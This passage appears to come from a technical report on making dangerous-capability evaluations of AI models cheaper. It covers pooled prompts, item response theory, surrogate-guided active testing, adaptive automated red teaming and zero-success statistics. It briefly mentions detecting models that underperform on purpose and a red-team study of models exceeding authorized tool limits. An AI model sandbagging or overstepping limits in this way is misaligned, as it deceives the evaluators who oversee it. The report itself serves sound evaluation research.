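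Current models seem to lose less. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved alone in all three attempts and combined up to 20 of them in one prompt. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten problems per prompt, or about 0.7 correct answers per prompt. With random groups of six problems from the whole benchmark, its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. None of the models tested showed this kind of loss on two sets of questions that require little reasoning.

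For short questions, an evaluator could probably put several probes in one prompt without losing much accuracy. The effect on a capability with a 30% success rate is much less clear. Such a capability has a 2.7% chance of passing the three-out-of-three selection, so the experiment mostly covers problems that a model solves reliably. The problems were also short compared with agent tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of 689 tokens for each GPQA question it answered alone, while AISI's cyber tasks can take millions.

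Prompts that ask for a single total are closer to pooled queries that return counts. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on eight simple tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. It used only items that every model had classified correctly when given one at a time, and counted an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right. On every task except arithmetic, the average success rate stayed above 60% for lists of fewer than 50 items. Every model fell below 20% at 2,000 items. The number of items affected results more than prompt length did.

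Requiring an exact total is a strict standard. If a model classifies each item correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right only 61% of the time, even if it never miscounts. A decoder that tolerates noise could still use a total that is off by one. But if only one capability in the pool is present, undercounting by one would miss it.

### A pooled system that worked

Image moderation shows what pooling can achieve when engineers design the whole system for it. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, wanted to find rare objectionable images, such as pictures of firearms, without running a full neural network on every image. They split the network in two:

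1. The first part processes each image once and produces a map of its features.
2. The system merges the maps of eight images by taking the largest value at each point.
3. The second part reads the merged map and reports how many of the eight images are objectionable.
4. A decoder uses the counts from overlapping pools to work out which images they are.

For every 100 images, the system used 50 pools, with each image in four of them. The reported counts were usually within one of the true count. Halving the number of tests cut computation by only 39%, because the first part of the network still had to process every image. The resources each probe uses limit the savings from pooled queries in the same way.

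Ghosh and colleagues compared the processing time for a million images, including decoding, with Dorfman's scheme in pools of eight.

| Share of objectionable images | Separate testing | Dorfman's scheme | Pools that return counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,899 seconds | 2,081 seconds | 3,004 seconds |
| 3% | 5,899 seconds | 2,925 seconds | 2,991 seconds |
| 10% | 5,899 seconds | 4,315 seconds | 2,984 seconds |

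When 3% of capabilities were present, as in the running example, the two pooled methods took about the same time. Counts had another advantage. If one pool missed an image, the decoder could often recover it from the other three, whereas in Dorfman's scheme a wrongly negative pool clears every image in it.

The system counted well partly because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the network on thousands of pools with known contents. An evaluator can't train the model under test this way without changing the model they want to measure. But they could train a separate grader to count successes in a bundle of transcripts, so joint grading is probably the best use of this approach.

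Even a trained counter may do worse on unfamiliar material. Ghosh and colleagues also tried to detect off-topic images from categories absent from the training data. This version wrongly flagged 11% of the pools that contained no such image, compared with 2% for firearms, and often miscounted pools that contained two or more. A grader trained on familiar kinds of success could have similar trouble with a new kind.

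### Do the parts of a prompt add up?

Some methods for explaining language models' answers rely on a form of additivity. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) estimates which sentences in a document led a model to a particular answer. It removes random sets of sentences, records how likely the model is to give the same answer each time, and uses the lasso to estimate each sentence's effect. This is the pooling model *y* = *Ax* + *e*, with sentences in place of capabilities. ContextCite often predicts the effect of removing sentences well from a few dozen trials, which suggests that a sparse additive model can be a good approximation.

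ProxySPEX and the related method SPEX estimate interactions between parts of a prompt as well as the effect of each part. They reproduce a model's outputs more accurately than purely additive methods, so at least some interactions matter. Both assume that only a small share of the possible interactions are important, and an evaluator would have to assume the same about interactions among the probes in a pool.

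These findings may not carry over to capability probes. ContextCite adds up effects on the log-odds of an answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and effects that add on this scale do not add as success rates. Suppose two hints each raise the log-odds of success by 2, starting from −4. The success rate goes from 1.8% to 12% with one hint and to 50% with both, so the second hint adds nearly four times as many percentage points as the first.

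These methods also measure how parts of a prompt affect one response. In a pooled capability test, the model has to do several tasks, and evaluators need to know whether it does each one as well as it would alone. The experiments with shared prompts test this more directly, and their results depend heavily on how much reasoning the problems need.

### Why pooled results fall short or overshoot

Models reason less about each problem when a prompt contains several. Li and colleagues gave each problem a tag, which let them count the reasoning tokens a model used on it. In a prompt with *k* problems, each problem got roughly *k*ᵐ times as many tokens as it did alone, with a median *m* of −0.54. At that rate, each of ten problems gets about 29% of its usual reasoning. Most responses used less than a quarter of the space available, so a lack of space does not explain the drop. Pan and colleagues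 likewise found that raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference.

Researchers disagree about how harmful this is. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that batching cut token use by about 76% with little loss of accuracy, and argues that models save the most tokens on easier questions. Li and colleagues found that models shortened their reasoning by about the same proportion on long and short problems. The models still used more tokens on harder problems, but often too few to solve them. Pooling is therefore most likely to hide capabilities that take many tokens to show.

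Pooling only the problems that models can still answer well with fewer tokens is a partial remedy. Li and colleagues measured how sensitive each problem was to sharing a prompt and kept the sensitive ones in smaller groups. This reduced token use by 43% on average without lowering accuracy. The method worked much less well on problems they had not measured, for which they had to predict sensitivity. The average saving on GPQA Diamond was then 9%, and for Claude Opus 5 it was 0.5%, with accuracy two points lower than when it answered problems one at a time. An evaluator with new probes would also be relying on predictions.

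The position and order of problems in a prompt can also affect the result. In Pan and colleagues' tests, models did better on problems near the start and sometimes skipped later ones. They also did worse when the hardest problems came first. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of position in text classification, and Chen and colleagues found little effect of order on counting, so position and order seem to matter mainly for problems that need long reasoning.

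In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) dealt with order effects by shuffling the questions, repeating the prompt and taking a majority vote on each answer. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 90.6% with one question per prompt and 72.8% with 64. Voting over nine shuffled rounds raised the latter to 86.3%. Shuffling would also help an evaluator, but majority voting would not. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, most of its nine attempts would fail in 90% of cases, so the evaluator should count any verified success.

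One alarming probe can make a model refuse the whole prompt. If each probe independently has a 5% chance of causing this, the model will refuse a pool of 8 probes 34% of the time and a pool of 25 probes 72% of the time. An evaluator who records refusals as failures would wrongly rule out every capability tested in those pools. It is better to discard the result and run the probes separately, or to use a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions.

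One probe can also make another easier. If one probe is to find a flaw in a program and the next is to exploit a named flaw in that program, the second reveals the answer to the first. Grouping unrelated problems may also raise scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.2% on GSM8K problems given one at a time and 91.3% on problems grouped in shared prompts, although Pan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so an evaluator should check the results for each probe as well as the total.

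### Running a pilot

An evaluator can measure interference before committing to a pooled design:

1. Choose about ten known positives, which are probes for capabilities the model has already shown. Capabilities carried over from the previous model are a good source. Their success rates should be close to the lowest rate the evaluator needs to detect, because probes that the model always solves may hide the problem.
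2. Prepare known negatives, which are probes the model cannot solve. They should look like the real ones, such as an exploitation task after the evaluator has patched the flaw.
3. Run each known positive alone in fresh runs. Reusing the runs that led to its selection would overstate its success rate, because some probes will have been chosen after a lucky streak.
4. Place one known positive among known negatives in pools of several sizes, varying its position and companions. Raise the token limit in proportion to the number of probes. Also run pools with no positives, to check for false alarms, and pools with two if the decoder uses graded scores.
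5. Record refusals and skipped probes separately from failed attempts.
6. For each pool size, subtract the sum of the separate success rates from the average pooled result. The difference is the estimated interference.
7. Compare the interference with what the decoder can tolerate, and then keep the pool size, reduce it or test the capabilities separately.

The known negatives need to be realistic because most probes in a sparse pool are ones the model can't solve. A model may put much of its effort into them and have little left for the one it can solve. The main experiments by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues would not show this because they combined only items the models could handle individually.

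For yes-or-no decoding, the tolerance is the lowest pooled success rate at which pooling still uses fewer queries than separate testing. For graded scores, the tolerance is the largest interference at which the decoder still meets the evaluator's error target. The evaluator can find it by simulation: they create a list with a few positive scores, calculate the pooled totals, add noise and the measured interference, and run the decoder many times.

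This pilot uses invented numbers. An evaluator plans to use Dorfman's scheme on the running example and wants at most a 5% chance of missing any of the three capabilities that are present. Setup uses 9 units of the budget and each probe uses 1, so separate testing uses 12,000, as before. The evaluator runs 120 queries at each pool size, each containing one known positive.

| Pool size | Successes in 120 | Success rate | Interference (points) | Lowest rate at which pooling pays | Repeats needed per pool | Cost of testing the full list |
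|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate) | 36 | 30% | | | 12 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 34 | 28% | −2 | 21% | 15 | 9,090 |
| 4 | 30 | 25% | −5 | 14% | 17 | 7,205 |
| 8 | 18 | 15% | −15 | 12% | 30 | 9,870 |

The costs assume the worst case, in which the three present capabilities fall into different pools, and include 14 separate attempts at every capability in a positive pool. With pools of four, the evaluator queries 25 pools 17 times each at 13 per query, which costs 5,525. Testing the 12 capabilities in the three positive pools adds 1,680.

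Pools of four are the best choice here, so the evaluator should reduce the pools from eight to four. The measured loss of 5 points with pools of four has a standard error of about 6, so it could be due to chance. Even the lower 95% confidence limit for the pooled success rate, about 19%, is above the 14% needed for pooling to be worthwhile. For pools of eight, the same limit is about 10%, below the required 12%. If pools of two had also fallen below their required rate, separate testing would have been safer.

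The pilot's 480 queries in the table use 6,120 units of the budget, and another 60 queries on pools of four known negatives would bring the total to 6,900. Pools of four save only 4,795 units on one list, so the pilot uses more than it saves unless the evaluator also applies the result to a second list of similar probes. If setup took 1 unit and each probe took 9, none of these pool sizes would save any budget even without interference, so there would be no reason to run the pilot.

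Reusing a pilot's result on another model is riskier. Li and colleagues compared which problems models did worse on in shared prompts, and found a correlation of 0.81 between prompt sizes for the same model but only 0.24 between different models. An evaluator could reuse a pilot for several lists of similar probes on one model, but should run at least a small new pilot when the model changes.

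## Choosing test items adaptively instead of pooling them

Interference arises because probes share a query. An evaluator can avoid it by running each probe alone, and can still save queries by running fewer probes and using earlier results to choose each one. Schools and licensing bodies already test people this way, a method called computerized adaptive testing. Candidates get a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

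This method relies on correlation between tasks, not sparsity, so it can work whether the model can do three of the tasks or ninety.

### Ability, difficulty and information

Adaptive tests usually rest on item response theory. Its two-parameter logistic version is Jo and Wilson's formula from earlier, rewritten so that a test-taker with ability *θ* succeeds on item *j* with probability

*P*ⱼ(*θ*) = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ* − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

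In this form, the difficulty *b*ⱼ is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and *a*ⱼ is the item's discrimination. The evaluator estimates both values for every item from the results of earlier models, a step called calibration.

An item's Fisher information measures how much its result should narrow the estimate of ability:

*I*ⱼ(*θ*) = *a*ⱼ² *P*ⱼ(*θ*)(1 − *P*ⱼ(*θ*)).

It peaks at *a*ⱼ²/4, when the chance of success is 50%, and is close to zero for items the model is almost sure to pass or fail. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied the following loop to language models:

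1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average on the calibrated scale.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and run the item with the most.
3. Record success (*x*ⱼ = 1) or failure (*x*ⱼ = 0).
4. Update the estimate using all results so far, and return to step 2.

For the update, the evaluator can assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take the most probable ability given the results. That value solves

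*θ* = Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ(*θ*)),

and its standard error is roughly 1/√(1 + Σ *I*ⱼ(*θ*)), with both sums running over the items used so far.

### Two steps with numbers

Suppose an evaluator has four calibrated cyber tasks, with these invented values:

| Task | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
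| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | already used |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Task B gives the most information at the starting estimate, so the evaluator runs it. The model has a 27% chance of success at that estimate, and it succeeds. The new estimate is 0.75, the solution to *θ* = 2(1 − *P*_B(*θ*)), and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.72.

At 0.75, task C has gone from least to most informative. The model has an 18% chance of passing it and fails. The estimate now solves *θ* = 2(1 − *P*_B(*θ*)) − 2*P*_C(*θ*), which gives 0.61, with a standard error of 0.63. Task A would come next.

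Reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes at least 11 items if each has a discrimination of 2, and at least 41 if each has a discrimination of 1. A bank with a few highly discriminating items therefore allows a much shorter test.

Fisher information doesn't account for the cost of running an item. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives items lower priority the more tokens they use. With this adjustment, average error fell below 7% within 50,000 tokens, while random selection needed almost 400,000 to reach the same level. Picking only the cheapest items did not work well. Agent tasks can differ in cost a hundredfold, as Irregular's do, so for them, dividing each item's information by its expected cost seems a sensible default.

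### How much adaptive selection saved

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested the loop on six benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 models on each. For each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models, calibrated the items on the others, and ranked the ten using a small number of adaptively chosen items. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly. The table shows when adaptive selection first reached a correlation of 0.90.

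| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Items saved | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
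| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | none | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Wherever the method reached a correlation of 0.90, it saved at least 80% of the items. But random sampling also saves many items. On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test, 234 random questions gave a correlation of 0.91, so adaptive selection saved at most two thirds of the questions compared with random sampling. On HarmBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, it saved nothing over random sampling.

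On SafetyBench, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling except on very short tests. Random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. At 19 questions, the adaptive method led by 0.71 to 0.46. It fell behind on longer tests possibly because the questions that separate models most sharply cover only some of SafetyBench's seven categories. A fixed subset drawn evenly from four levels of difficulty did better, at 0.91.

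In theory, adaptive selection helps most when a few items discriminate far better than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the discrimination values by their mean. WMDP-Bio had the highest ratio, at 0.97. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much adaptive selection helps, because SimpleSafety had the lowest, at 0.46, and still gained clearly.

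Adaptive selection also has to wait for each result before choosing the next item. As an alternative, Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets, adding at each step the item that most reduced the total standard error across the calibration models. An evaluator can run all the items in a subset at once, as with pools fixed in advance. These subsets saved 80% to 99.8% of items on the benchmarks, excluding HarmBench, where adaptive selection had reached 0.90.

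### How many abilities one test should cover

Placing models on a single ability scale requires assuming that the items measure one thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities on each benchmark and looked for a few factors that could account for the correlations between these abilities. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

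| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The factor names label patterns in the data, and the evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. OR-Bench-Hard scores run in the opposite direction because models score higher by answering harmless requests that look harmful, which strict models refuse.

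Combining such scores carelessly can undo the benefit of good item selection. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive items produced a ranking that correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. An evaluator should therefore decide which capabilities belong on the same scale before choosing items, and cyber and biology tasks probably need separate ones.

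To test shorter versions, they held out a quarter of the models in each of 20 random splits. Ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, while using 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The ranking correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

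They also built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor. For refusal strictness, its typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For contextual harm, the errors were 0.065 and 0.067, so choosing items carefully barely reduced the error.

The two studies appear to disagree about HarmBench, where one found an advantage over random items and the other found none. They used different models and different numbers of items, and one measured errors in scores while the other measured rankings. Either way, the gain from choosing items well is largest when the budget allows only a few dozen at most. (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use the fitted item values to look for models that underperform on purpose.)

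### Why a good ranking does not settle a danger threshold

The two studies cover 13 different benchmarks, and only WMDP-Bio comes close to measuring a dangerous capability. Most of the others test whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully. A model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still be able to write a working exploit once someone removes its safeguards. Even WMDP-Bio tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and answering those is easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

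Rankings also don't show which models exceed a threshold. Ten models with success rates from 1% to 10% can have the same order as ten with rates from 41% to 50%, but at a threshold of 30%, only the second group has the capability. Serious mistakes are also possible at a correlation of 0.90. If a short test put the most dangerous of ten models in fourth place and kept the others in order, the correlation would still be 0.93.

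An ability estimate is more useful because the evaluator can use it in the formula to predict a success rate. Suppose task C tests for the dangerous capability, the threshold is a 30% success rate, and a longer test gives an ability estimate of 0.61 with a standard error of 0.3. The predicted success rate on C is 14%, but the 95% interval for ability runs from 0.02 to 1.19, which corresponds to success rates from 5% to 35%. Because that range includes the threshold, the evaluator cannot yet call the capability absent.

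Bringing the top of that interval below 30% takes at least 17 items with a discrimination of 2, assuming the estimate stays the same. If the model never succeeds at task C, nine failures on C itself meet the usual 4% standard without any assumptions about other tasks. The ability scale is useful when one set of items supports verdicts on many capabilities. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the model is above or below a cut-off can also choose the items most informative there, as some pass-or-fail exams do.

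The predicted success rate is also ambiguous, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response from each model on each item. A prediction of 30% could mean that every model of that ability succeeds in 30% of its runs, or that 30% of those models always succeed and the rest never do. Whether a model has a capability depends on its own success rate over repeated runs, so the evaluator needs repeated runs in the calibration data or on the items that matter most.

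An adaptive test can easily miss capabilities that do not fit its scale. In the running example, suppose the three present capabilities are unrelated to the ability that the other items measure. An adaptive test that runs ten of the 100 probes is then no better at finding them than a random draw of ten, which misses all three 73% of the time.

### When a new model is stronger than all the old ones

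Calibration can cost more than the testing it replaces. Spagliardi and colleagues paid only about $100 to run 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, because multiple-choice questions are cheap. At AISI's average of $10 a run, putting 29 models through 100 agent tasks once each would cost $29,000, compared with $9,000 for testing one new model separately. If adaptive testing saved 90% of that $9,000, the total savings would exceed the cost of calibration by the fourth new model.

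A small calibration set can also make the best items look more informative than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%.

Some new models will not follow the score patterns of older ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from known scores, and its prediction error varied about 40-fold across 84 models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that an adaptive subset may stop representing the full benchmark, and that some methods depend on well-calibrated historical data.

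A model stronger than every calibration model passes nearly every item, and the assumption that abilities cluster around zero then pulls its estimate down. In the worked example, a model that passed all four tasks would get an estimate of about 1.5, whether its true ability was 3 or 30. More items of the same kind would barely help. For a model with an ability of 4, the evaluator would need nearly 40 tasks like the hardest of those four to get as much information as one well-chosen task gives.

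The items that could reveal such a model may be missing from the bank. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all models got the same result, because those items don't help to compare models. This filter would also remove a dangerous task that no earlier model has solved. The task's difficulty can't be estimated either, because any sufficiently high value fits the data equally well. An evaluator should keep these tasks in a separate list and run them on every new model.

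Neither study tested this situation directly, because both chose their held-out models at random. A more demanding test would calibrate the items on weaker models and hold out the strongest. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item values describe a particular population of models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their short tests may not stay informative for future models.

A possible remedy is to extend the scale as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler statistical model in which all items have the same discrimination. The procedure first places a new AI model on the scale using items of known difficulty. If those items do not cover the new model's level, it finds new items near the boundary between the model's successes and failures, and runs them on the original panel of models to estimate their difficulty. This avoids repeating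 the whole calibration. But if every panel model fails a new item, the panel results show only that the item is hard. Its place on the scale then depends mainly on the new model's results and the statistical assumptions.

### Letting a cheaper model pick the questions

Active testing needs only one helper model, called a surrogate, instead of a large calibration set. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate a model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model's answers get worse. The method suits an evaluator who has many questions but can get correct answers, or labels, for only some of them.

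1. Show the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt.
2. Have it predict the answer to every question in the pool.
3. Use those predictions to estimate how large the target model's loss will be on each question.
4. Draw questions at random, favouring those with a high expected loss.
5. Label the drawn questions and average the target's losses, giving less weight to questions that had a high chance of selection.

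Without the weights, the target would look worse than it is, because the sample contains too many hard questions. For the *m*th of *M* draws from a pool of *N*, the weight is

*v*ₘ = 1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1)

where *q*ₘ is the probability with which the method picked that question. Take the first of ten draws from a pool of 100. A question with an average chance of selection, 1%, gets a weight of 1. At 5% the weight is 0.27, and at 0.5% it is 1.91. The weighted average is unbiased even when the surrogate is poor, although a poor surrogate can make it noisier.

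Berrada and colleagues tested the method on text classification and on MMLU, mostly with Llama 2 models. Across four classification datasets, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling. The typical reduction was between 25% and 50%, and the largest was about 80%. Squared error falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction saves about a third of the labels. This is a smaller saving than the best results from item response theory, but the method needs no results from earlier models.

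The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for choosing questions for a 70-billion-parameter target. Berrada and colleagues also found that the surrogate's predictions could replace the target's when choosing questions, so the evaluator can run the target on only the questions drawn.

The method fails when the surrogate is too weak. On MMLU, selecting items with a surrogate that answered 42% of questions correctly was generally no better than selecting them at random when the target was the larger model. This problem would be common with the hardest dangerous tasks, because a cheap model may fail all of them and give no indication of which ones a stronger model can solve.

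Wrong labels did more damage. On a set of film-review sentences, one combination of surrogate and target had more than three times the squared error of random sampling after 400 labels, and removing suspect examples eliminated the problem. The likely reason is that both models predicted the right answer for the mislabeled sentences, so the method rarely selected them. When it did select one, the wrong label produced a large loss, and the low chance of selection gave that loss a large weight. A dangerous capability that the surrogate did not predict could distort the estimate similarly, so an evaluator should inspect every surprising result. Active testing seems best suited to estimating an average when expert grading is the main expense.

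### Moving queries toward weaknesses during a run

An evaluator can also shift queries between risk categories as results come in. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model fail. One model writes a test prompt, the target responds, and another model judges the response. The system uses this judgment in choosing both the next category and the next prompt.

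The system chooses a category by Thompson sampling. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures by the target, it draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with three failures in five tests has a distribution with a mean of 57%. A category with no failures in one test has a mean of 33% but a wider spread, so it still gets the higher draw 21% of the time.

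In one run of 99 tests, the system first tried each of 12 categories once and found no failures. The first failure came on test 13. Of the 87 tests after the initial pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with replaying fixed prompts on up to seven models. The adaptive system found a higher failure rate for every model with a baseline, and the gap was widest for agents using tools. They did not report confidence intervals. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reallocating queries from the effect of rewriting prompts, so the benefit of reallocation alone is unknown.

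The failure rates from such a search are not comparable with those from a fixed test. Suppose a model fails half the time in two categories and 2% of the time in ten others. If each category gets the same number of tests, the overall failure rate is 10%. If two thirds of the tests go to the two weak categories, the rate rises to 34%, although the model behaves the same way. Weighting the categories equally would largely correct for this, but not for the rewritten prompts. The weights used in active testing do not help either, because they require a fixed pool and known chances of selection.

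The measured failure rate depended mostly on the prompt writer. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, the rate ranged from 8% to 77% across 49 combinations of prompt writer and judge. With fixed prompts, it ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge. The prompt writer accounted for 74% of the variation in the adaptive results and the judge for about 6%, with the rest due to particular pairings or chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their rates as what the search discovered, not as estimates of how often a model fails in use.

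Reallocation can also miss weaknesses that a fixed test detects. In tests of whether models stay within authorized limits when using tools, four of the seven targets had an average risk score of zero under the adaptive system but a positive score on the fixed prompts. The two conditions used different tests, and the number of tests in each is unclear, so the difference may partly reflect chance.

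The rule should change slightly when the evaluator is testing for a list of dangerous capabilities. Once a model has a verified success on one capability, repeating that test adds little, so the next queries should go to related capabilities that are still unresolved. The evaluator should also reserve a minimum number of attempts for every capability, because in the running example a model that has a capability still fails its first attempt 70% of the time.

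## Deciding when to stop and what a run of failures proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a model can do. Failures cannot prove that a model is incapable of a task, because a model that has failed 50 times may succeed on the next attempt. They can only limit how high its success rate is likely to be.

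### The arithmetic of zero successes

If a model succeeds at rate *p* and its runs are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim that the rate is below *p* with at most a 5% chance of error, the evaluator needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

A threshold of 1% requires 299 failures, and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995. The count is about 3/*p* for a small threshold *p* because ln 0.05 is close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

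The formula also gives an upper limit on the success rate. After *n* attempts that all fail, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) restates this standard result.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In the running example, nine failures per capability therefore support only the claim that the success rate is below 28%. Supporting a claim of below 1% for each of the 97 absent capabilities would take about 29,000 runs, which would cost $290,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run.

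The 95% confidence level means that if the model's true success rate were 1% or higher, the evaluator would see 299 straight failures at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the capability is absent. That probability also depends on how likely the capability was before the test.

A model below the threshold can still fail this test. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs. Evaluators who want to tolerate an occasional success, perhaps because graders make mistakes, can decide in advance to do more runs and allow one success in 473 or two in 628.

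### Independent runs and representative prompts

The figure of 299 assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each and the correlation is 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

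New tasks are therefore usually worth more than repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this on a benchmark of 99 Python problems, where repeating runs could narrow the uncertainty by at most 23%. It recommends running each problem two or three times as a pilot, then using the rest of the budget on new problems. An evaluator with only one probe for a capability can't add new tasks, so 299 failures put an upper bound on the success rate for that probe alone.

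Published results sometimes leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a problem with 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure gives the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses with one, which is the rate users would experience.

The prompts must also represent the conditions the claim covers. If a capability appears only with a kind of prompt that attackers often use but evaluators rarely test, a run of failures is almost no evidence that attackers will fail too. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

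According to AISI, a run of failures also needs evidence of strong elicitation to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. AISI advises placing less confidence in this conclusion as results approach the danger threshold.

### Absence claims for a whole group

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that all ten capabilities in a group have rates below 1%. Testing each one separately takes 10 × 299 = 2,990 queries. Each test can use the same standard as it would alone, although running many tests usually requires a stricter one because the chances of error add up. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a rate of 1% or more. The evaluator would then make the claim only if all 299 queries for that capability failed, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the results for the other nine.

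The standard has to be stricter if the evaluator reports each capability separately and declares absent any that pass. If all ten had rates of exactly 1%, at least one would pass by luck about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, so each capability is allowed 0.5% instead of 5% and needs 528 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* derives this correction and another, due to Simes, for evaluations of several capabilities.

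Putting all ten probes in every query can reduce the number of queries. If the probes don't interfere with each other, a capability with a success rate of at least 1% produces a success in at least 1% of the pooled queries, so 299 failed queries rule it out. If pooling halves each probe's success rate, a capability at the 1% threshold produces a success in only 0.5% of queries, and the evaluator needs 598 failed queries to rule it out. Refused queries don't count toward either total.

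The next table converts these counts with the earlier cost model.

| Design | Queries | Probe attempts | Cost with setup 9, probe 1 | Cost with setup 1, probe 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 2,990 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 29,900 |
| Pools of ten, no interference | 299 | 2,990 | 5,681 | 27,209 |
| Pools of ten, success rates halved | 598 | 5,980 | 11,362 | 54,418 |

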